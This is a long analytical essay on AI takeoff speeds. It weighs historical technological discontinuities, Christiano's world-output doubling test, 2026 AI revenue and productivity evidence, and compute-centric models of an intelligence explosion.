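The version in the bottom row, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, is the only one whose jump equals more than ten years of progress at the past rate. Most of that jump disappears on hardware closer to Crazy Stone's, which had 32 processors and no graphics chips. The past rate is a guess, though. At 100 points a year, the jump would equal 18 years of progress in the bottom row and still under three in the top row.

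Effort changed as much as computing power. Crazy Stone was mainly the work of one programmer, Rémi Coulom, while DeepMind's paper has twenty authors and the company had Google's money. The new method also had a precedent in December 2014, when a team that included DeepMind researchers reported a neural network that beat GNU Go in 97% of games without looking ahead. AlphaGo therefore looks like a modest jump caused by a large increase in effort on a problem that few people had been paid to solve. Progress in the following years fit Grace's pattern of faster growth. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, scored 5,185 on four of Google's chips, a gain of more than 900 points a year. These later ratings depend mostly on matches between DeepMind's own programs, which tends to exaggerate differences.

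AlphaFold 2 is harder to reconcile with the gradual view. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and about 90 is as good as an experiment. On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy, the best team's typical score stayed at roughly 40 or below for the decade to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored 58.9 on these proteins in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 in 2020.

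The size of that jump depends on which years count as the trend. If the score was about 35 in 2006, it rose by about two points a year up to 2018, and AlphaFold 2's gain of 28 points put it about twelve years ahead of trend. If the trend starts in 2016, the score was rising by more than nine points a year, and AlphaFold 2 was about one year ahead. AI Impacts keeps the old trend after a single leap and adopts the faster one only after two in a row, so it would count the jump as twelve years. DeepMind accounted for less of the 2018 leap than it seemed to, because the next two teams scored 52.5 and 52.4. In 2020 no other team came close.

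Computing power explains little of this jump. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks, with far less computing than OpenAI used for GPT-3 the same year. The team was larger than most academic groups, with more than thirty authors on the paper, but CASP had been running since 1994 and many laboratories had wanted to solve the problem for even longer. A new design from one team made most of the difference. By July 2021, after DeepMind had described its approach only in outline, a university group had built a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This suggests the idea was not very hard to follow once someone had shown that it worked.

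A twelve-year jump in predicting protein shapes is evidence that a single laboratory can leap ahead in AI on something many people care about. Because the measure is narrow, the jump isn't evidence that general ability leaps in the same way.

### From a count of jumps to a probability

Nuño Sempere made a separate list of jumps in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, and his estimates can differ widely from those of AI Impacts. Both studied the *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship of 1858. AI Impacts compared its weight with the growth of Royal Navy warships and found a jump of about 400 years. Sempere used its length, which no ship exceeded until 1899, and found a jump of about 40 years. Weight grows roughly as the cube of length, so a ship five times as heavy need be only about 1.7 times as long. Warship growth had also been accelerating, and AI Impacts found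 that the jump falls to between 11 and 13 years if that acceleration is assumed to continue.

The ship never filled its holds and lost money for years. It set a record that few others were trying to set, as did the Paris gun, which the Germans built more to frighten people than to destroy things. Such cases are better evidence about one determined engineer or one general staff than about competitive technologies.

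Sempere also found four jumps in the time taken to travel round the world, and was most confident about the aeroplane journey of 1931. It cut the record from 21 days to 8, which was 11 years ahead of trend if progress is measured in days and about 40 if it is measured in halvings. He warned that it is hard to estimate a base rate from cases he noticed because they were surprising, and suggested working through a list of branches of engineering instead.

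AI Impacts accepts the same objection. It chose trends in which somebody suspected a jump, and describes its figures as a loose upper bound for technologies of that kind. The data also contain mistakes. In January 2023 the group added a note to its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) to say that the page had uncorrected errors, which it thought did not affect the conclusion. Grace expected many details to change on closer inspection, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. The choice of trends pushes the figures up, but the researchers often examined only part of a trend's history, so they will have missed some jumps.

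Even with perfect data, one would have to choose which measure to use. Large, robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. The rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per trend in a decade. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend.

The last figure is the most relevant to the question about AI. Suppose a measure rises from 0 to 100 over a thousand years and gains 14 of those points in a single jump. The chance of a jump in any given year is one in a thousand, but a level picked at random has a 14% chance of lying inside the jump. AGI is a level that AI will have to pass, if it ever arrives, so the chance of passing it in a jump is more like the 14%. That is several times higher than you would estimate from the yearly rate, whereas the 2018 review assumed the chance was "quite low".

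The 14% is probably too high for a technology that wasn't picked because someone suspected a jump, and much too high for a measure that many firms are competing to improve. In another respect it is too low, because it leaves out jumps of ten to a hundred years. It also leaves out jumps of two or three years, which would hardly matter for bridges. But when AI is improving quickly, a laboratory two years ahead of everyone else might have an overwhelming lead. Grace listed the distribution of smaller steps among the things nobody had yet studied, and it may be the most useful thing left to find out from this data.

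### Precedents in world output

Unlike these measures, Christiano's test concerns the output of the whole world. Christiano conceded two exceptions, the doublings that ended in 4000 BC and 3000 BC, which come from Kokotajlo's check of the test, *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020). The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, because slower doublings had led up to it.

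The older case rests on an extrapolation. Near the end of the period before farming, output of about $1.8 billion a year took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that pace it would have needed about 45,000 years to double, so a doubling within 24,000 years is unlikely. The group found one near miss after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years after a long stretch without a doubling. It didn't count this because output had fallen over the previous two centuries, following an earlier doubling.

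If output has grown from $1.8 billion to about $100 trillion, it has doubled about sixteen times, so the two exceptions give a rate of one in eight. That rate is too unreliable to use as a forecast, because the two exceptions are next to each other, they fall in the part of the record where the figures are little more than guesses, and the group later marked its own spreadsheet as temporarily wrong. None of the ten great technological jumps is visible in the output record, including the atomic bomb, which was 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

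## Whether partial AI systems have been worth deploying

Christiano's argument that useful weaker systems come first makes two claims about partial AI, meaning systems that can do some of the work people do but not all of it. It claims that people find these systems worth paying for, and that they transform the economy, with growth nearly as fast as a stronger AI would bring. The first claim could be true without the second. The Atlantic telegraph was very valuable to the merchants who used it, but its arrival isn't visible in the record of world output, and partial AI might turn out the same way. In that case, AI companies can get rich while the rest of the world carries on as before, a possibility Yudkowsky did not dispute in 2021.

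### When half a job is worth doing

AI Impacts compared a partial AGI to half a word processor. A word processor that can't save documents is useless, but a spelling checker is useful even though it does only a small part of a writer's job, because the writer does the rest. Economists call two things complements when having one makes the other more valuable. Whether a partial AI complements a worker depends largely on how easily the worker can catch its mistakes.

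Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the worker spends ten minutes explaining the task and checking the result, and does the job by hand if the result is bad. If the AI succeeds half the time, the task takes 40 minutes on average. The tool saves time if it succeeds more than one time in six. If explaining and checking take 40 minutes, it has to succeed more than two times in three.

When an AI works alone, no one corrects its mistakes. If a job has twenty steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore more than double the value of an AI working alone, much as Yudkowsky's thresholds would suggest.

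The second claim is harder to support, because a partial AI speeds up only some of the work in an economy. Faster architects don't get more houses built if every bricklayer is already busy. The table shows how much total output rises when AI speeds up a tenth of all work and the rest stays the same.

| Speedup on a tenth of all work | Output gain if people want goods in fixed proportions | Output gain if people keep spending the same share on each good |
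|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 26% |
| 100 times | 11% | 58% |
| 1,000 times | 11% | 100% |

In the middle column, the gain comes from workers moving to the unautomated jobs, so it cannot exceed 11%. In the last column, people buy far more of whatever AI makes cheap. Farming has behaved more like the middle column, since people can eat only so much and spend a smaller share of their income on food as farms become more productive.

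With fixed proportions, AI has to take over half of all work before output doubles. But such bottlenecks don't necessarily make a takeoff fast. Suppose AI takes over an extra tenth of all work each year, and the freed workers move to what remains. Output first doubles within a single year when AI's share of the work goes from 80% to 90%. Over the previous four years, as that share rose from 40% to 80%, output had already tripled, so this economy easily passes Christiano's test.

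Any steady takeover that lasts at least four years also passes, while one that lasts three years fails. Davidson's three-year takeoff is close to the borderline if firms adopt AI as soon as it can do the work. The last unautomated steps cause a sudden change only if AI learns many of them at about the same time.

### What customers pay

The clearest evidence for the first claim is that people now pay a lot for AI. Companies usually report this revenue as a run rate, which projects a recent period's sales over twelve months. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives Anthropic's own figures for its run rate, about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and about $81 billion a month later.

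OpenAI's figure is less certain. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put the company's run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said publicly that it had ended September with close to $50 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure.

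In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion in annualized revenue. That is hard to reconcile with its sales for the quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, also citing an unnamed source, gives $10 billion for the three months to September, or $40 billion a year. To reach $70 billion, sales at the end of the quarter would have had to run 75% above the quarter's average, while Friar's figure requires only about 25%.

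The two companies also count revenue differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian summary of the press reports, Anthropic includes all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Adding the two run rates together therefore gives only a rough total.

Anthropic's sales growth was extremely steep, but it fits Christiano's argument because each weaker generation of products earned something before the next earned more. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* reports $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

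Christiano expected people to deploy a weaker AI as soon as it repaid its cost. Revenue alone doesn't show whether AI systems have done so. In the third quarter, OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic lost $567 million on nearly $17 billion. OpenAI therefore still depends on investors, who are paying partly for what AI might do later. Both companies' costs include developing future models, so their losses don't show that they sell current models for less than it costs to run them.

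Most people who use AI pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people alive. The free users must find ChatGPT worth their time, but this is weaker evidence of its value than if they paid for it.

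Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. A firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does.

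Spending is more concentrated than use. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 each, and about 250 paying at least $10 million. Mint attributes most of the company's growth to its coding tool, Claude Code. This is consistent with code being easier to check than some other work. A programmer can often find out whether code works by running it, while a lawyer may have to read an entire contract to know whether it is sound.

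OpenAI's flat sales in October and November are weaker evidence against the first claim than they seem. The people quoted in Hindustan Times mainly blamed the disappointing launch of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Sales can move to a slightly better rival, as in Yudkowsky's Amazon example, and a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic is still paying for partial AI.

### What the tools do for the people who use them

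People can pay for a tool that doesn't help them, so experiments are a useful check on sales. In one of the most encouraging studies, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained much more. The assistant used an early OpenAI language model that was far from able to do the whole job, but agents could read a suggestion in seconds and ignore it if it was wrong.

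METR's 2025 trial gave the opposite result for experts. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

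An AI system can slow developers down even when it often succeeds. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. If explaining it to the AI and checking the result take 40 minutes, the AI succeeds a little under half the time, and failed tasks are redone by hand, the average task takes 71 minutes, or 19% longer. The developers in the trial knew their projects well enough to work quickly by hand, and the projects were so large that errors in a plausible change could take a while to find. The trial is poor evidence about beginners or small new programs, and it used models that are now well out of date.

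METR tried again later in 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these results were unreliable because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Their refusal suggests that they had come to find the tools valuable, in which case the trial would have understated the gains. But developers in the first trial had also been sure, wrongly, that AI was helping them.

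When AI speeds up one part of a job, finished output may increase much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A bottleneck could account for the whole difference between the increase in coding and the increase in releases. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and planning, testing and agreeing on changes make up the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, the number of releases rises by 30%. Even instant coding would raise it by only 56%. The downloads suggest that demand is a further limit, since people don't necessarily want more software just because developers can make it. Some of the extra coding may also have been worth little.

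Company profits are harder to interpret. In its 2026 survey, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. One would expect that share to rise if AI were transforming these businesses.

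However, profit doesn't fully measure a tool's value. If every insurer buys the same AI and processes claims for half the cost, competition may push the savings into lower premiums, leaving profits unchanged. A survey of companies would miss this benefit to customers. The survey is therefore better evidence that AI hasn't given most companies using it an advantage over their rivals than that it has been useless to them.

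### How far world output is from the test

The second claim looks much weaker than the first. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), using International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts, puts world output in 2026 at just over $128 trillion. The latest run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $131 billion, or 0.10% of that. Their actual third-quarter sales, projected over a year, come to 0.08%. The run rates are 0.11% of the World Bank's $118 trillion figure for 2025, which appears in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

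This comparison gives only a sense of scale. It leaves out other AI companies, and much of the revenue pays for chips and electricity that the national accounts already count elsewhere. Customers presumably get more from AI than they pay for it, but even if the benefits were worth ten times the two companies' revenue, they would be about 1% of world output.

World growth hasn't sped up either. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports growth of 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At 3.1% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. The eight-year doubling in Christiano's sequence would require about 9% a year. The 2026 shortfall of six percentage points is about $7.6 trillion, almost 60 times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

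AI may be adding more to the economy than is visible in total output. The IMF's forecast for 2026 includes a rise of nearly 41% in oil prices, and its economists think the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage. But part of that boom is demand for chips and other equipment, which raises output while companies are building AI, whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

Forecasts that AI will have a large effect can still fall well short of the test. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact will reach $22.5 trillion through 2031, which Anthropic thinks is probably too low. If the annual impact grows evenly from zero over the six years from 2026, it raises annual output by about another $1.1 trillion each year. That adds a little under one percentage point to annual growth, compared with the roughly six extra points needed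 for output to double in eight years.

A popular technology may also never do much for growth. In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, Dourado remarked that anyone who predicted online video would make no meaningful contribution to growth would have been right. One commenter replied that he had watched videos to learn how to repair several things at home that he would otherwise have hired a professional to fix. This left him better off but probably lowered measured output.

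The strongest reason to take the second claim seriously is how fast AI revenue has grown. The combined quarterly sales of OpenAI and Anthropic rose between five- and sixfold in the year to September 2026. If that growth continued, their sales would exceed 15% of world output within about three years. But it would probably be too fast for Christiano's test, because it is well above the limit of about threefold a year in the toy economy that illustrated the test.

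Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's sales rose 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. If OpenAI's run rate stayed flat in October while Anthropic's rose by $10 billion, their combined run rate grew at about 2.6-fold a year, just inside the limit. One month is little evidence, and nobody knows whether growth near that rate could last while revenue rises another hundredfold.

### If AGI comes soon

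After the 2021 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that Christiano's view of takeoff is in tension with the expectation that AGI will arrive soon. If AGI came in 2030, he argued, the world economy should be doubling in 2029, should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028, and should probably have been accelerating when he wrote, which it was not. He thought Christiano agreed, and recalled him saying in conversation that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years. Kokotajlo asked to be corrected if he had misdescribed this.

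The IMF's figures increase the tension. If growth in 2027 matches the IMF's forecast, the world would then need the growth shown in the table to pass the four-year test.

| First year in which output doubles | Last four years in which it could double beforehand | Growth needed after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2025 to 2028 | 81% in 2028 |
| 2030 | 2026 to 2029 | 37% a year for two years |
| 2031 | 2027 to 2030 | 25% a year for three years |
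| 2032 | 2028 to 2031 | 19% a year for four years |

Kokotajlo's example, in the top row, now looks almost impossible. The bottom row still requires growth to rise more than fivefold in a single year, or to make up for a slower start with even faster growth later. Anyone who expects output to double within a year by the early 2030s should therefore expect the world to fail Christiano's test. The date of AGI matters less, because if AGI takes decades to spread through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it could arrive in 2029 without causing any one-year doubling. The test would then remain undecided.

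People can resolve the tension between slow takeoff and AGI within ten years by giving up either belief. Kokotajlo wrote that he had mostly become more doubtful of a slow takeoff, while Cotra and Christiano had mostly become more doubtful that AGI would come within ten years. Which belief a person comes to doubt more depends on how confident they were in each. Suppose two people each give slow takeoff a 60% chance, treat the timing of AGI as independent of it, and then decide that AGI within ten years would rule out a slow takeoff. If the first person had given AGI within ten years a 20% chance, that falls to 9%, and slow takeoff falls to 55%. If the second had given it an 80% chance, that falls to 62%, and slow takeoff falls to 23%.

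### Whether anything since 2018 counts as evidence

People still disagree about whether the years since 2018 have tested Christiano's view at all. In one recent forum discussion, a participant argued that they mostly haven't, because the old dispute was about the rate of progress once AI is much more advanced than it is now. World output has not gone through any of Christiano's doublings, and AI has had no discernible effect on it. Takeoff in his sense therefore hasn't begun, and people have had little chance to see whether it will be slow.

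Another participant replied that takeoff had begun, but under conditions nobody had modelled. People used to think of takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but programs that aren't AGI now have abilities that most people would once have thought only AGI could have, and they already help mathematicians and programmers. The first participant answered that Christiano had predicted the world would already be transformed by the time very powerful AI arrived, and that it clearly hasn't been. Anyone who thinks takeoff has begun, or expects it to finish within a few years, is therefore describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

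The first participant seems right about world output, but the revenue figures are a test of Christiano's 2021 prediction that coding assistants would become increasingly important. Five years later, a coding assistant was the main source of growth for a company with a run rate of $81 billion. This is some evidence for his view, since that growth would not have happened if partial AI had stayed in the laboratory until the last idea was found. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had allowed for such profits.

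The uneven abilities that the second participant described also fit the idea that bottlenecks limit growth. An AI can be better than most people at mathematics and still add little to economic output if other steps that people must do hold up production. If developers fill the gaps in AI's abilities one at a time over four years or more, growth should rise early enough for the world to pass Christiano's test. If many of the gaps have a common cause, such as a language model's inability to retain what it learns on the job, one improvement could fill them together. Sales of today's systems are weak evidence of which is more likely, because customers pay for what the systems can already do.

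## Whether competition and investment smooth progress

A single improvement could fill many of AI's gaps at once only if nobody had already found and sold most of it. Christiano thought an industry as large as AI was unlikely to have missed such an improvement. When thousands of well-paid people are trying to improve something, they make the easy improvements early, and the remaining ones take a lot of work.

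Suppose each team in a field has a 1% chance per year of finding a particular valuable idea. With three teams, the idea has a 50% chance of going undiscovered for 23 years. With 300 teams, there is a 95% chance that someone finds it in the first year. Undiscovered ideas therefore accumulate in small fields, and a newcomer with a big budget can find many of them quickly, which is roughly what DeepMind did in Go.

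Progress is also steadier in large fields because chance averages out over more ideas. If a year's progress comes from about four ideas of equal size, chance alone makes the total vary by about half from year to year. With 100 ideas, it varies by about a tenth.

Both calculations assume that the teams search independently, and the second assumes that no idea is much bigger than the rest. If 300 teams are all refining the same design, they may be not much more likely than three teams to find a different one.

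### The 2021 argument about secrets

In September 2021 Christiano, Yudkowsky and several colleagues argued about how often valuable secrets remain in big industries. They took the term "secret" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for an important truth that gives an advantage to the few people who know it.

Christiano believed that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong regularity, and that bigger returns attract more people, which he considered a slightly weaker one. He thought the Wright brothers had so few competitors because an aeroplane had to become much better before it was worth much. He expected AI, by contrast, to be a giant industry by the time it transformed the world, and he made the testable prediction that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew.

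Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said Christiano's argument also required that AGI cost something like $100 billion, that several parties spend $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion buy a lot of benefit. He said the work sometimes takes 20 or 200 people, and that groups of core researchers often don't scale well past 50. In that case, an industry can multiply its budget by a hundred without getting much better at the core research.

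His other evidence was Steve Jobs, who he said could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to run Apple, despite having billions of people to choose from and almost unlimited money to offer. If people have so few near equals, he saw no reason to expect AI projects to be more closely matched. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also took part, answered that Jobs looked like the kind of outlier an ordinary distribution of traits would produce, since very few people are near the top on several traits at once and large markets magnify the differences between them. Shulman thought the same kind of data implied that leaders in advanced technology are months to a few years ahead of their followers.

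Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a more basic objection, that even a perfectly efficient market can't price a physical fact nobody has discovered, so the state of the industry may be a poor guide to what the first general AI will be able to do. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, was bothered that the same reasoning would make him take seriously any startup with a plausible story about revolutionising its industry. Thiel had backed many such companies working on physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to its original vision. That record is fair evidence that big secrets are rare, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, which, as Bensinger pointed out, has already allowed humans to take over the world.

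A LessWrong reader objected that the prediction depends on how one defines a field. In 1903, very few people worked on powered flight, but a fair number worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any jump, a defender of Christiano could therefore say that the winning approach had been a tiny field of its own. Christiano replied that in big areas, people usually notice a new approach while it is still worse than the old one, and invest a significant fraction of what the old one gets. This makes the theory easier to test, because one can look up how much money a new method attracted before it took the lead.

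### When a large gain can survive

Even in a crowded industry, some approaches can attract few developers. Hundreds of laboratories were working on protein shapes, but AlphaFold 2 came from one of them. Brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects could be another such approach if nearly all the money goes to language models.

Governments can also fund work that no investor would, and hide the results, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Rivals can't copy a half-finished system they don't know about. Christiano accepted that private companies could cause smaller surprises in a similar way. A project might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything, so that its steady progress looks like a leap to outsiders. He thought such surprises were already becoming rarer in AI.

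The argument that somebody would have built the half-price version six months earlier depends on at least one investor recognising what that version would be worth. Investors may all underestimate it, in which case nobody builds it, and when one of them changes their mind, the others may follow within months.

The last exception is an overhang. Shulman and Anders Sandberg described the hardware version in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. Chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the right software, so the longer the search takes, the more copies of the first human-level AI people can run. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, finding the software ten years after the hardware is sufficient means having 16 times as much computing power per dollar as there would be with no delay. A 20-year delay means having 256 times as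 much.

Competition reduces a hardware overhang only if people can profit from the hardware before someone discovers the missing idea. AI companies now keep most of their chips busy with training runs and paying customers. But a company can stop serving customers and move its chips to something better, so hardware that is in use can be an overhang too.

### A tenfold rise in spending

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on its largest training run one year and $1 billion the next. If better algorithms double what each unit of computing achieves each year, and computing power per dollar rises by a third, the effective computing used in training grows about 27-fold that year. The table shows how far above trend this is for different rates of earlier spending growth.

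| Earlier growth in spending | Normal yearly growth in the input | Progress in the year of the big run | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7-fold | 3.3 years | 2.3 |
| Doubling each year | 5.3-fold | 2.0 years | 1.0 |
| Tripling each year | 8-fold | 1.6 years | 0.6 |

Even the top row's lead of 2.3 years is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a large jump, though it could matter a great deal in AI. It is a jump relative to the measure's past trend, but it is also a catch-up if the $1 billion run would have repaid its cost years earlier and nobody had tried it. Competition makes the bottom row more likely than the top one, because a firm that holds its spending flat for years risks losing to a rival that spends more.

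A catch-up can't be repeated many times, because three more tenfold rises in spending would bring the cost of a single training run to $1 trillion, or about 0.8% of world output. The table also measures only inputs. If capability crosses a threshold along the way, a modest rise in spending could still have a very large effect.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives the fullest quantitative version of the gradual view. It is built around effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. For the largest training run, effective compute is the product of software quality, computing power per dollar and dollars spent. All three grow with investment, and they grow faster once AI does some of the research and raises economic output, which pays for larger runs.

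He then estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guesses that closing the gap might take two more improvements that big, or about 100,000 times the compute. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% bigger brains score about five IQ points higher. If that relationship held, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to close the gap and might correspond to only 100 times the training compute. He admits that this treats intelligence as one scale, although AI may be far better at some tasks than others.

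The table shows how long the crossing takes as he adds detail.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by average speed, with people doing all the research | 8 |
| Fuller model of investment, with people doing all the research | 12 |
| Same model, with AI automating more and more of the work | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

The last figure is lower partly because the simulations drop combinations in which AI at the time could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, which shrinks the typical gap. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs last under ten months and another tenth last more than twelve years.

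This model has no sudden steps, but its typical takeoff isn't slow by Christiano's test. World output would double in 8.4 years at the pace reached five years before full automation, in 2.4 years at the pace two years before, and in 0.7 years at the pace one year before. On a smooth curve through those figures, output grows roughly 1.8-fold in the four years before it first doubles within a single year, just short of the doubling the test requires. This estimate is approximate because the figures are medians from separate simulations. Davidson also thinks the model's growth rates are too high because it leaves out delays in deployment.

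Investment can make progress both smoother and faster, because it narrows the gaps in capability between successive systems and shortens the time between them. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains that takeoffs of under a year depend heavily on developers quickly devoting a larger share of the world's chips to training.

Davidson's model assumes smooth progress, so it doesn't show that competition causes it. In the model, ability rises continuously with effective compute and AGI comes from scaling up known methods, which rules out a sudden jump from discovering a missing ingredient. Outside the model, Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human range. He also doesn't model firms' reasons for investing. Spending speeds up at a "wake-up", when AI can automate about 6% of tasks,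 and then grows at rates he bases partly on past booms in semiconductors and wartime production of munitions.

Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thought Davidson's date for the wake-up, about 2034, already looked far too late in 2023, and that a real wake-up would be gradual. He also suspected that forecasters adjust their parameters until the answer sounds sensible, and Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. It was hard to find settings that avoided an explosion in research, except by assuming that extra researchers added very little or that the tasks AI couldn't do held up everything else. He thought those assumptions didn't fit the rest of the economy. But it has never had 100 million artificial researchers, so it may be a poor guide.

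### Later models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the wake-up in Davidson's model with investment that responds to what AI can do. Building chip factories and data centres too quickly costs extra, and an optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much computing automation will need. But one benevolent planner makes all the decisions, because Epoch wanted to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. Competing firms might spend more than the planner or duplicate each other's research, so *GATE* can't show the effect of competition. Both models also leave out data, which firms can't always buy more of.

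The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a later stage of AI development, from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Its predicted date for full automation of coding is three to five years later than in the group's earlier model, largely because it models AI as speeding up research less before that point. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

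*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same two milestones and the same 18 months. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research, and that AI at the second milestone makes research ten times as fast as AI at the first. Under those assumptions, the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Progress is continuous throughout, but someone who judged its speed by the first year would badly underestimate how fast it goes afterward.

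Whether progress would speed up like this is still uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Its 22 authors include Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites estimates from three areas of AI that put the returns to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9. A value above 1 means that progress would accelerate once AI does all the research. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

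Several things could hinder an intelligence explosion. If the computing power needed for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause one. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these frictions mixed or indirect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers, so it leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

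Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the strengths of the links in each feedback loop. For illustration, suppose that a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 6%, and each 1% of extra research output improves the next AI by 0.8%. The original 10% improvement then leads to a further improvement of about 5%, and later improvements keep shrinking unless something else adds to them. Their rough calculation suggests that the real loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

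### Leads and spending in the industry

The AI industry of the past few years mostly fits Christiano's picture. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median spell at the top lasted about seven weeks. The best score rises about 14 points a year, so it gains about two points in that time. If one laboratory had found a secret worth years of progress, its rivals would not have kept overtaking it. But the leading laboratories use broadly similar methods, so this evidence doesn't show how long a rival would need to match a very different method.

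Open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months, which fits the shorter end of the range Shulman gave in 2021. That gap is small at today's pace, but the same four months could mean a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a project four months behind at the start is about 6% of the distance behind. If it stays four months behind, it will have covered about 41% of the distance when the leader finishes. Frequent changes of leader now therefore give little reassurance that no project will gain a decisive strategic advantage later.

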